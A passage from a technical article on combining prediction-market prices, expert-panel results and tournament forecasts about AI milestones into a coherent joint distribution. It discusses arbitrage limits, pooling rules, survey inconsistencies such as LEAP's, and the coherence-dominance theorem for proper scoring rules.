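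In a Polymarket question with three answers, NO shares on the first two always pay the same as $1 plus a YES share on the third. Polymarket's conversion tool lets traders exchange the NO shares for the dollar and the YES share immediately, but not the other way round. Gebele and colleagues estimate a profit of $1.12 million over their whole sample, 97% of it through this tool. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, they found 36 episodes of mispricing that the tool could exploit and 2,098 in the opposite direction. This suggests that contradictions disappear when traders can get their money back immediately. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they analysed, 366 lasted for nearly the whole hour observed. The tool works only among the answers to one question, so it can't keep prices consistent across separate questions about AI.

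### Why gaps persist

Because trading has costs, prices can contradict each other slightly without giving traders an arbitrage profit. One cost is the spread, the difference between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) found an average spread of 5.1 cents in 999 fairly small markets on Kalshi, an American exchange. A trader who buys at the higher price pays about half the spread above the midpoint on each contract. With such spreads, C's midpoint could be 5 cents above B's before the trade in the example became profitable, and fees would increase the gap required. Thin trading also limits how much anyone can earn. The gaps that Saguillo and colleagues found between linked questions appeared mostly when few people were trading, and the largest possible profit averaged around $100.

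An analyst can handle both problems with the tolerances described in the last section. She can require the fitted probability to lie between the highest price anyone offers to pay and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, instead of treating the last traded price as exact.

For AI milestones, the time until settlement matters more. The trade on B and C earns a guaranteed €0.04 on €0.96, but if neither contract settles for four years, that is only about 1% a year. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most €0.85 for a guaranteed €1 in four years, so C would have to cost nearly 15 cents more than B before the guaranteed profit alone justified the trade.

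The same delay distorts individual prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) models a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait until payout. Its example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO traded at around $0.96 for months, which implied a 4% chance of his return. Few traders can have believed the chance was that high, but buying NO meant locking up money for most of the year.

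The researchers estimated the discount from Polymarket contracts whose outcomes seemed nearly certain. These implied an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they selected the highest prices at each time horizon. Even those prices may reflect some doubt about the outcome, which would make the estimates too high. Among contracts priced at $0.90 or more, prices were further below the actual payout frequency the longer the contracts had left to run. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this trend, but improved Brier scores by less than 1% in every group of contracts.

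The discount can't apply equally to both sides of a contract, because Polymarket will exchange a YES and a NO share for $1 at any time, so their prices must add up to about $1. If the likely side is too cheap, the unlikely side must be too expensive. Suppose everyone agrees that a milestone has a 1% chance by a deadline two years away and a 3% chance by one four years away. If NO buyers want a 4% annual return, YES will cost about 8 cents for the first deadline and 17 cents for the second. These prices are coherent because the later deadline has the higher price, but both are far too high as probabilities. The size of the error is less certain than its direction, because the 4% rate was estimated mostly from much shorter contracts. For prices near 50 cents, the direction is also unclear, because buyers on both sides want compensation for waiting.

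Paying interest on the locked money reduces the problem. Kalshi does so, and Polymarket has paid 4% on selected long-dated positions. Nearly certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the exchanges also differ in users, fees and questions.

Differences in wording prevent traders from treating contracts on two exchanges as interchangeable. Gebele and Matthes compared the descriptions and settlement rules of more than 100,000 events on ten exchanges and found that about 6% had an equivalent or logically related event on another exchange. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices were typically still inconsistent by 2–4% after trading costs. For the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket settled when the main news networks declared a winner, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, their prices differed by about 3 cents on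 average and at times by 7.

The definition of general AI is much more open to dispute than the result of an election, so an analyst who takes prices from two exchanges should first compare their settlement rules. If the rules differ, she can enter the contracts as two milestones and add a logical relation only where meeting one contract's rules implies meeting the other's.

### Prices for joint contracts

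Some exchanges sell contracts, known as parlays or combos, that pay only if several events all happen. On Kalshi, a trader asks for a price on a particular combination and dealers reply with quotes. Rana and colleagues found an average spread of 11.9 cents for these contracts, more than twice that of single-event contracts. Some quotes also broke the Fréchet bounds, with a combination priced above one of its parts.

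Quoting the product of the single-event prices would be simpler but would lose money. Suppose a market maker sells "A and B" at 0.6 × 0.3 = €0.18 when the true probability is 0.256. An informed trader expects to gain almost 8 cents per share. She can keep buying at €0.18 because her purchases don't change either single-event price.

ParlayMarket, the design that Rana and colleagues propose, instead derives every price from one joint distribution,

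P(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where xᵢ is 1 if milestone i happens and 0 otherwise. Each θ adjusts the probability of one milestone, and each W sets the association between two. With only A and B, W is the logarithm of their odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 6 corresponds to W = 1.79. This is the maximum-entropy distribution for given marginals and pairwise probabilities. Ten milestones need 55 parameters instead of 1,023.

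The market maker learns the parameters from trades. A purchase of "A and B" is evidence that its price was too low, so the program shifts the parameters slightly to raise it. The program computes every price from the same parameters, so the prices of related contracts change at once and all prices remain coherent. Rana and colleagues prove that if the traders are well informed, the prices approach those of the best pairwise model. The market maker's expected loss while learning grows at most with the square of the number of milestones, and they show that no design can do better in the worst case, because every pair may have its own association to learn.

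Tests of the design used simulated markets and past Kalshi combos, where trading is much busier than it would be for most AI milestones. The pairwise model also can't represent a three-way association, no matter how many people trade on it.

### Whether a price is an average belief

Even a perfectly coherent set of prices need not equal what traders believe on average. The economist Charles Manski made this point in 2006 with a simple model in which traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. If YES costs p, those who think the event more likely than p spend their budgets on YES, and the others buy NO. Let f be the share of traders who buy YES. Each YES share needs a matching NO share, so

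f/p = (1 − f)/(1 − p),

which holds only if f = p. A price of €0.30 then means that 30% of traders put the probability above 0.30. Their average belief could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.51.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that this result depends on how traders treat risk. If each trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, she bets more of it the further her belief is from the price, but never all of it. Purchases and sales then balance only when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the price stays close to the average under many other assumptions about risk.

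The two models can give very different prices. Suppose that 30% of traders give general AI by 2030 a probability of 0.40 and the other 70% give it 0.05. Manski's model produces a price of €0.30, while logarithmic traders with equal wealth produce a price equal to their average probability, about €0.16. The second model is probably more accurate, because few people stake their entire budget on one contract. But the choice of model matters most when opinions are spread out, and opinions on AI timelines are unusually spread out. In both models, people with more money have more influence on the price.

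### What single prices leave open

If only the separate contracts trade, an analyst cannot use any of these mechanisms to determine how two milestones depend on each other. With A at €0.60 and B at €0.30, all four joint distributions in the first section's table are free of arbitrage. Price history may give a hint, because news that regularly moves both contracts in the same direction suggests a common cause, but in thin markets such movements are hard to distinguish from noise.

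A contract on "A and B" would supply the missing number, and so would a conditional contract on B that refunds all trades if A doesn't happen. Either would need a fairly narrow spread to be useful. Suppose buyers offer €0.20 for "A and B" and sellers ask €0.32, a spread close to the Kalshi average for combinations. P(A and B) can't exceed 0.30, so the quotes only limit it to between 0.20 and 0.30. The odds ratio could then be anything from 1.5 upwards.

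## Panel and tournament aggregates as inputs

A panel's result is usually a single number, whereas a market price comes with a range because buyers and sellers quote different figures. Nobody earns money by correcting a panel's number. Whether maximum entropy and iterative proportional fitting (IPF) can use that number depends on what it measures.

### What a constraint has to be

Maximum entropy treats each constraint as a known fact about the distribution being sought. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) points out that in practice people have data instead, and need a rule for turning data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its average in the data. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

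Averages and expected values differ most in small samples. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, derives a correction that shrinks as the sample grows. If all frequencies seemed equally likely beforehand, an event that occurred in 3 of 10 trials gets a corrected value of 0.333 instead of 0.300, while the correction for 3,000 of 10,000 trials is negligible. Caticha also notes that the averages of the data's squares and cubes can be calculated too, and that the data alone don't determine which of these averages should be constraints. He accepts a constraint only if there is separate reason to think the quantity matters to the question, and he still treats its value as an unknown to estimate. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) also rejects treating estimated values as exact, and argues that the laws of probability require the analyst to include their uncertainty in the analysis.

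A panel is a sample of opinions. Suppose 200 experts give milestone B (general AI by the end of 2030) an average probability of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021, and 2,000 experts would reduce it to 0.007. The larger panel gives a better estimate of what experts believe on average, but if the whole profession is too optimistic, adding experts doesn't bring that average closer to the actual chance of B.

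The mean is an expected value in one sense. If an analyst is going to adopt all the beliefs of a panelist picked at random, her probability of B before she knows who was picked is the panel's mean. The mean therefore belongs to a joint distribution, the average of the panelists' own, while a median generally doesn't belong to any.

### Medians that don't add up

Suppose three experts divide the arrival of general AI among three periods.

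| | By the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2035 | Later or never | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Each expert's forecasts are coherent, but the medians add up to 0.6. If an analyst enters the medians as constraints, IPF will never converge, and she may look for a mistaken expert when there isn't one.

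The result also depends on which probabilities the organisers ask for. If they ask for the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2035, the three experts answer 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the earlier deadline, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the later one. The medians are 0.2 and 0.8, so the years 2031 to 2035 now get a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, even though the experts' beliefs haven't changed.

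Medians for successive deadlines never contradict each other, because every coherent expert gives the later deadline at least as high a probability. The same is true of any two milestones where one implies the other. Medians can be inconsistent when two milestones overlap but neither implies the other. Suppose three experts give A (automated software engineering) probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and give B 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. If each treats the milestones as independent, they give "A and B" 0.45, 0.45 and 0.81. The medians are then 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.45 for "A and B", which is below the Fréchet lower bound of 0.8.

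Organisers like medians because a few extreme answers barely move them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025, reports medians for most questions. But when LEAP's experts divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in February 2026, the median answers were 23.7%, 50.2% and 20%, which total 93.9%. For questions of this kind, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses means so that the results add up to 100%.

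Taking the median of each quantile across experts gives too narrow a range for the panel, because it leaves out the disagreement between experts. LEAP's experts each gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%. When Murphy and colleagues averaged the experts' full distributions, the middle half of the result ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. An analyst who builds a distribution of arrival dates from median quartiles will make it too narrow in the same way.

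### Different people behind different figures

Means stay coherent only if the same people, with the same weights, answer every question. Take B and C (AI that matches the best humans at every task), where C implies B. Enthusiasts give B a probability of 0.40 and C 0.30, while sceptics give them 0.10 and 0.05. If enthusiasts make up 20% of those who answer about B but 80% of those who answer about C, the means are

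- B: 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16
- C: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

Aggregate forecasts can make the harder of two milestones look more likely than the easier one, even though no individual forecaster believes that. Something like this may have happened on Metaculus, where far fewer people forecast the gap between two AI milestones than forecast their dates.

Panels also lose members between waves. The number of LEAP experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, so figures from the two waves describe somewhat different groups. To measure how views had changed after nine months, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) who answered in both waves. Among the experts in this group,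 the average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. An analyst who combines one milestone from each wave also needs to use only people who answered in both, and even then the forecasts reflect the news available at different times.

LEAP corrects for uneven participation with IPF, which pollsters call raking. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI laboratories were 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Raking gives each respondent a weight so that the weighted panel roughly matches the invitation list in these and other traits. Murphy and colleagues report that the weights barely change their results. For a joint forecast, each respondent should keep the same weight across all milestones, because recalculating the weights for every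 question can create the kind of inconsistency that B and C show.

It is best to ask the same people related questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked panelists for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, and of one on that scale that AI directly causes. Since the second event implies the first, its average probability can't be higher if every panelist is coherent and answers both questions.

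### A gap of 69 years

Comparable groups can still give inconsistent forecasts. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116. The first means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second means that they could do so in every occupation. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should be possible at least as early, but the respondents put it 69 years later. The survey has long had this inconsistency. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

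The survey assigned these questions to respondents at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain so large a gap. How the questions were asked is a more likely explanation. Before answering about labour, respondents considered several specific occupations, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Only those who answered about tasks were told to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for a patient.

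*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers, so the dates from 2023 are mainly of historical interest. But a gap caused by wording may remain even if forecasts generally move earlier. If an analyst adjusts the two forecasts to fit the logical link between the milestones, she gets a compromise between two descriptions of the future that no respondent was asked to compare. It would be more informative to show the same people both definitions and ask how likely one milestone is without the other.

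### Disagreement makes milestones correlated

Suppose two experts each consider milestones A and B independent. One gives each milestone a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. Averaging their joint distributions gives "A and B" a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. But an analyst who sees only the mean marginals, 0.5 and 0.5, and applies maximum entropy gets 0.25.

| | P(both) | P(only A) | P(only B) | P(neither) | Odds ratio |
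|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two joint distributions | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 21 |
| Maximum entropy on the average marginals | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A and B are strongly dependent in the upper row, even though both experts treat them as independent, because the analyst is unsure which expert to trust. If A happens, the chance that the optimist is the better guide rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so her probability for B gets more weight. P(B | A) is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

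The covariance between two milestones, A and B, in the averaged distribution is the average covariance within each expert's distribution plus the covariance across experts between their probabilities for A and for B. Published marginals are not enough to calculate either part.

LEAP gives an idea of how large the part from disagreement can be. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's quantiles, averaged the distributions, and divided the total variance into uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance across all questions that allowed this. If disagreement accounts for the same share s of the variance for two yes-or-no milestones, A and B, and each expert treats them as independent, the averaged distribution gives them a correlation of r × s, where r is the correlation across experts between their probabilities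 for A and for B.

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the milestones have a correlation of 0.25. For marginals of 0.6 and 0.3, this raises P(A and B) from 0.18 to 0.236, about as much as the fast and slow worlds did in the third section. The 51% comes from questions about quantities, such as the share of work hours, so applying it to yes-or-no milestones is a guess. Experts do disagree widely about such milestones, though. When LEAP asked for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of its experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

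Disagreement among experts should not always be modelled as correlation between milestones. If the optimist defines "general AI" and "a whole job" more loosely than the sceptic, her two high answers reflect how she reads the questions, and learning that A happened under the official definition is weak evidence about B. Some people also tend to choose extreme numbers for everything. Experts' written reasons can help separate such habits from real disagreement about the pace of progress.

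### When the question is about the panel

A panel figure can also be a sound forecast of something other than the milestone. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

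titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. Consider a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

The organisers scored her by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. Under absolute error it would be 20%, because that is the more likely outcome. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

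An analyst could convert a forecaster's answer into a probability if she knew what share of the panel the forecaster expected in each case. If the shares were 90% and 20%, an answer of 23% would imply a probability of 0.03/0.70, or about 4%. If they were 90% and 10%, it would imply about 16%. But LEAP's panelists did not state these shares, and some misread the question. One superforecaster admitted that he had, and titotal suspects many others did too, because the question was three and a half pages long.

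The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The researchers defended the format, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas votes can be counted and used to score forecasts. They also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts both points but would have asked for the probability directly and added questions about the vote for scoring.

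A coherence check would not have caught the mistake, because shares of a panel add up to 100% just as probabilities do. An analyst has to read the question itself. In a later LEAP item, run in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask for a probability, but it was the probability that most panelists would agree that AGI exists. A joint table should list "most panelists agree that AGI exists" and "AGI exists" as separate milestones, linked by a conditional probability.

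### What tournaments reward

Tournaments give people more reason to think hard and answer honestly, but only about the questions that organisers score. If organisers score milestones A and B separately with the Brier score, a forecaster's total depends only on her two marginal probabilities and the outcomes. If she gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, she gets the same score whether she thinks the milestones are mutually exclusive or that B never happens without A.

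Organisers can score "A and B" as a separate question, but this gives forecasters only a weak incentive to think about dependence, particularly when they have many pairs to consider. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of "A and B" is 0.256 but, to save effort, multiplies her probabilities for A and B, 0.6 and 0.3, and states 0.18. Her expected Brier score worsens by (0.256 − 0.18)² = 0.006, on top of the 0.190 that she would expect from an honest answer.

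Prizes can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 forecasters all believe that a milestone has a probability of 0.6, and only the best score wins money. If the others state 0.6, someone who states 0.61 wins alone whenever the milestone happens. She has a 60% chance of the whole prize instead of a one-in-20 share of it. Adding questions normally weakens this incentive, since luck matters less. AI milestones weaken it less than unrelated questions would, because fast or slow progress can decide many of them at once.

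Forecasts of milestones decades away cannot be scored in time to be useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss how to find skilled forecasters when questions do not resolve for many years. They consider past accuracy, behaviour, dispositions, and intersubjective measures, which compare forecasters' answers with one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used one such measure, reciprocal scoring, under which a forecaster who believes 0.05 but expects the others to say 0.30 does best by answering 0.30.

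This kind of scoring can even reward incoherence if the target is the group's median. Someone who perfectly predicted the medians of the three experts above would state 0.2 for each period and win, even though her probabilities would add up to 0.6 rather than 1.

### Which averages preserve coherence

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean. If every forecaster's probabilities are coherent and each forecaster's weight is the same for every event, the pooled probabilities are coherent too. The next table applies other common pooling rules separately to each period in the three experts' forecasts. Extremising moves an average away from 0.5 because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. In this table, it doubles the log-odds of the mean.

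| Rule | Probability for each period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean) | 0.333 | 1 |
| Median | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic pool (mean of the log-odds) | 0.287 | 0.86 |
| Extremised mean | 0.200 | 0.60 |

The failures extend beyond this example. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more possible outcomes, the linear pool is essentially the only rule that combines forecasts one event at a time and always gives coherent probabilities. He assumed that the pool gives an event zero probability if every expert does.

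The logarithmic pool is coherent if the analyst applies it to a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes and rescales the pooled probabilities to add up to 1. But the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Pooling over all three periods gives "by the end of 2030" a probability of 0.333, and merging the two later periods before pooling lowers it to 0.287.

The linear and logarithmic pools also treat disagreement differently. A logarithmic pool of complete joint tables takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds ratios, so if every expert considers A and B independent, they are also independent in the pool. For the experts at 0.9 and 0.1, it gives P(A and B) = 0.25, where the linear pool gives 0.41. The logarithmic pool makes sense if each expert has separate evidence about each milestone, while the linear pool suits a case where one expert understands AI progress better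 and nobody knows which. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to concern the general pace of progress, which favours the linear pool.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that a logarithmic pool rules out any value that even one expert gives zero probability, while a linear pool keeps any value that at least one expert finds plausible. With logarithmic pooling, one panelist who calls "B without A" impossible could therefore put a zero in the IPF seed that IPF cannot change.

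Murphy and colleagues cite a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts, as the linear pool does, gives a miscalibrated one, which is the usual reason for extremising. An analyst can extremise without losing coherence by squaring every cell of the joint table and rescaling the cells to add up to 1. But this also squares the odds ratio. In the two-expert example, the ratio would rise from 21 to about 430, which is hard to justify.

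### Repairing before or after averaging

If individual panelists' forecasts are incoherent, the analyst can repair each panelist's forecasts and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks when the order matters. In his example, Amira assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows the final probability of a pandemic when Amira has a weight of 0.4.

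| Pool | Distance used for the repair | Repair, then average | Average, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared distance | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Relative entropy | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Logarithmic | Relative entropy | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Logarithmic | Squared distance | 0.458 | 0.496 |

Pooling forecasts before repairing them gives the same result as repairing them first, provided the pool and the repair match. Consider exclusive outcomes that cover all possibilities. Arithmetic pooling matches the squared-distance repair, which adds the same amount to each probability, because arithmetic means preserve sums. Geometric pooling matches the relative-entropy repair, which multiplies each probability by the same factor, because geometric means preserve products. (Pettigrew uses a version of relative entropy for numbers that need not add up to 1.) Pettigrew argues that a good reason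 to use one pool is therefore also a reason to use the matching distance, and vice versa.

When milestones overlap, repairing each expert's forecasts before averaging can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose one expert gives B 0.30 and "A and B" 0.36, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.20. Both consider A likely enough that its probability doesn't affect the repair. Repairing the first expert's forecasts by squared distance gives 0.33 for both, and averaging then gives 0.365 and 0.265. Averaging first gives 0.35 and 0.28, which need no repair. The chance of "B without A" is therefore 0.10 when repairing first and 0.07 when averaging first.

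The difference comes from the −0.06 that the first expert's numbers imply for "B without A". Repairing first raises it to zero, while averaging first lets it offset some of the other expert's 0.20. If contradictions are random slips, averaging first is better because it lets them cancel, whereas repairs to this inequality always push in the same direction. However, averaging first also hides contradictions that show someone misunderstood the question.

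### Working from individual answers

Individual answers, linked across questions by an anonymous code for each person, solve several of these problems. The analyst can build a joint distribution for each person and average them with one weight per person. The next table does this for three experts whose mean forecasts match the running example. P(A and B) appears twice, once with each expert treating the milestones as independent and once with each expert's odds ratio set to 6.

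| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B), independent | P(A and B), odds ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.174 |
| Expert 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.068 |
| Mean of the experts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.230 | 0.273 |
| Fitted to the mean marginals only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.256 |

Fitting to the means alone gives a lower value in both columns because it leaves out the dependence that comes from disagreement among the experts. The analyst should still check where her odds ratio of 6 comes from. If she calculated it from an averaged table, it already includes that dependence, and applying it to each expert would count the dependence twice.

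Experts' views on how milestones depend on each other remain the hardest input to obtain. Dong and colleagues explain that asking people for a joint distribution is very difficult, so researchers usually ask for separate marginals and combine them. Asking each panelist one or two conditional questions, with different pairs of milestones spread across the panel, would be a reasonable compromise.

An aggregate can give more weight to people who have shown more skill. Dong and colleagues interviewed eight experts about flows of steel in the American economy and weighted them by Cooke's method. The experts first answered questions whose true answers the researchers knew. Each expert's weight was proportional to an accuracy score multiplied by a score for how informative the answers were. For AI, such test questions would have to concern the near future, and skill at answering them may not carry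 over to forecasts for 2040.

Any repair still needed can weight each mean by its sampling error. Suppose 200 experts give a mean of 0.30 for P(B), another 30 give a mean of 0.36 for P(A and B), and answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The standard errors are 0.021 and 0.055. Least squares weights each mean by one over its squared standard error, so P(B) gets almost seven times the weight, and the repair sets both probabilities to 0.308.

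These weights don't account for mistakes that the experts share. The analyst can allow for such mistakes by adding a shared error that does not shrink as the panel grows. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared errors become 0.0105 and 0.0130, the weights are nearly equal, and the repair gives 0.327. Delphi panels, where experts see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own, need a larger shared error because the procedure itself produces some of the agreement.

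With individual answers, the analyst can also see how much the joint forecast depends on who happened to respond. She draws a new panel of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping each person's answers on A and B together, then recalculates everything from repair to averaging. A thousand repetitions give a range for P(A and B). This range leaves out the error that respondents share, so it is a lower limit on the uncertainty.

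## Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

Repairing and averaging can make contradictory forecasts coherent, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong. A theorem guarantees that the right repair lowers the total error over a set of events, whichever of them occur. It doesn't guarantee that each forecast in the set improves, and in studies with real outcomes the size of the gain varies widely.

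### The theorem

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster who states probabilities for several events. Her penalty is the sum of her scores for all of them under a continuous proper scoring rule, and lower is better. The theorem has two parts:

- If her forecasts are incoherent, there is a coherent set of forecasts with a lower penalty in every possible outcome.
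- If her forecasts are coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

De Finetti had already studied this question for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues extend the result to all continuous proper scoring rules.

Suppose forecasters give B (general AI by the end of 2030) a probability of 0.40 and C (AI that matches the best humans at every task by then) 0.50. C implies B, so giving C the higher probability is incoherent. The closest coherent values are 0.45 for both. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for two forecasts about a candidate's winning margin. The table shows the Brier scores before and after this adjustment.

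| By the end of 2030 | Score for B | Score for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.3600 → 0.3025 | 0.2500 → 0.3025 | 0.610 → 0.605 |
| B happens without C | 0.3600 → 0.3025 | 0.2500 → 0.2025 | 0.610 → 0.505 |
| Neither happens | 0.1600 → 0.2025 | 0.2500 → 0.2025 | 0.410 → 0.405 |

The total falls in all three cases.

Geometry explains why. Write each possible outcome as a point, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Here the points are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the actual outcome. Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of the three points, so they fill the triangle between them. Call the incoherent forecast f, the closest point in the triangle g, and any other point in the triangle y. The angle at g between f and y must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step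 from g towards y would lead closer to f. It follows that

(distance from f to y)² ≥ (distance from g to y)² + (distance from f to g)².

This holds for all points in the triangle, including the three outcomes. The repair therefore lowers the total by at least the squared distance it moves the forecast, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in the example.

The second part of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule. A coherent forecast matches some joint distribution. A person who believes that distribution expects a larger penalty from any other forecast, so the other forecast must receive a larger penalty in at least one outcome.

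For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Let φ(x) be minus the score that someone expects if she believes x and states x. The divergence for one event is

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

which is how much someone who believes y worsens her expected score by stating x. For the Brier score it is (y − x)². For the logarithmic score it is the version of relative entropy that the fourth section called f(p, q), with p as the fitted probability and q as the stated one. The inequality above still holds with divergences in place of squared distances, and so does the rest of the argument.

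The repair has to match the scoring rule. In the fourth section's example, three events have forecast probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99, and exactly one of them happens. The repair that minimizes squared distance changes these probabilities to 0, 0.305 and 0.695. If the first event then happens, this repair raises the logarithmic penalty from 7.8 to infinity, while the repair that matches the logarithmic score lowers it from 7.8 to 7.0.

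The theorem can also fail if the score is not proper. Under absolute error, the forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 have a total error of 1.1 if both events happen and 0.9 if neither does. Any change that lowers one of these totals raises the other, so no coherent forecast is better in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the theorem, and that no still weaker one would do.

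### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the total score. In the example, the score for C gets worse if both milestones arrive, and the score for B gets worse if neither does. Yuan and colleagues point out that the repair can make a correct forecast worse. If the true probabilities are 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C, the forecast for B was already correct, and moving it to 0.45 makes it less accurate. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, moving both forecasts to 0.45 improves both.

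The choice of weights matters when some questions count more than others. Suppose a ministry cares three times as much about C as about B and weights their scores to match. If both milestones arrive, the equal-weight repair raises the weighted total from 1.11 to 1.21, which is worse. The theorem still applies if the repair uses the same weights as the score. Both forecasts then move to 0.475, and the weighted total falls to 1.10. But if an analyst asks about C only to check the forecast for B, and nobody will score C, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the repair will improve the score for B.

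The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. A gain of 0.005 is about 1% of the total in the example. In the running example, where P(B) = 0.30 conflicts with P(A and B) = 0.36, moving both to 0.33 guarantees a gain of only 0.0018. The guaranteed gain is especially small for small contradictions, because halving the distance between the original and repaired forecasts divides it by four.

The largest improvement in the table, 0.105, comes if B happens without C, even though the repaired forecasts give that outcome a probability of zero. Scoring B and C separately does not penalise this zero, but scoring their combined outcome would.

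The theorem compares an incoherent forecast only with certain coherent forecasts near it, so it does not imply that every coherent forecast is more accurate than every incoherent one. A forecaster who gives both milestones 0.95 is coherent, but if neither arrives, her total squared error is 1.805, while the incoherent forecaster's is 0.41. How much making forecasts coherent helps in practice depends on how incoherent people's forecasts are and which of them are wrong.

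### Experiments with people

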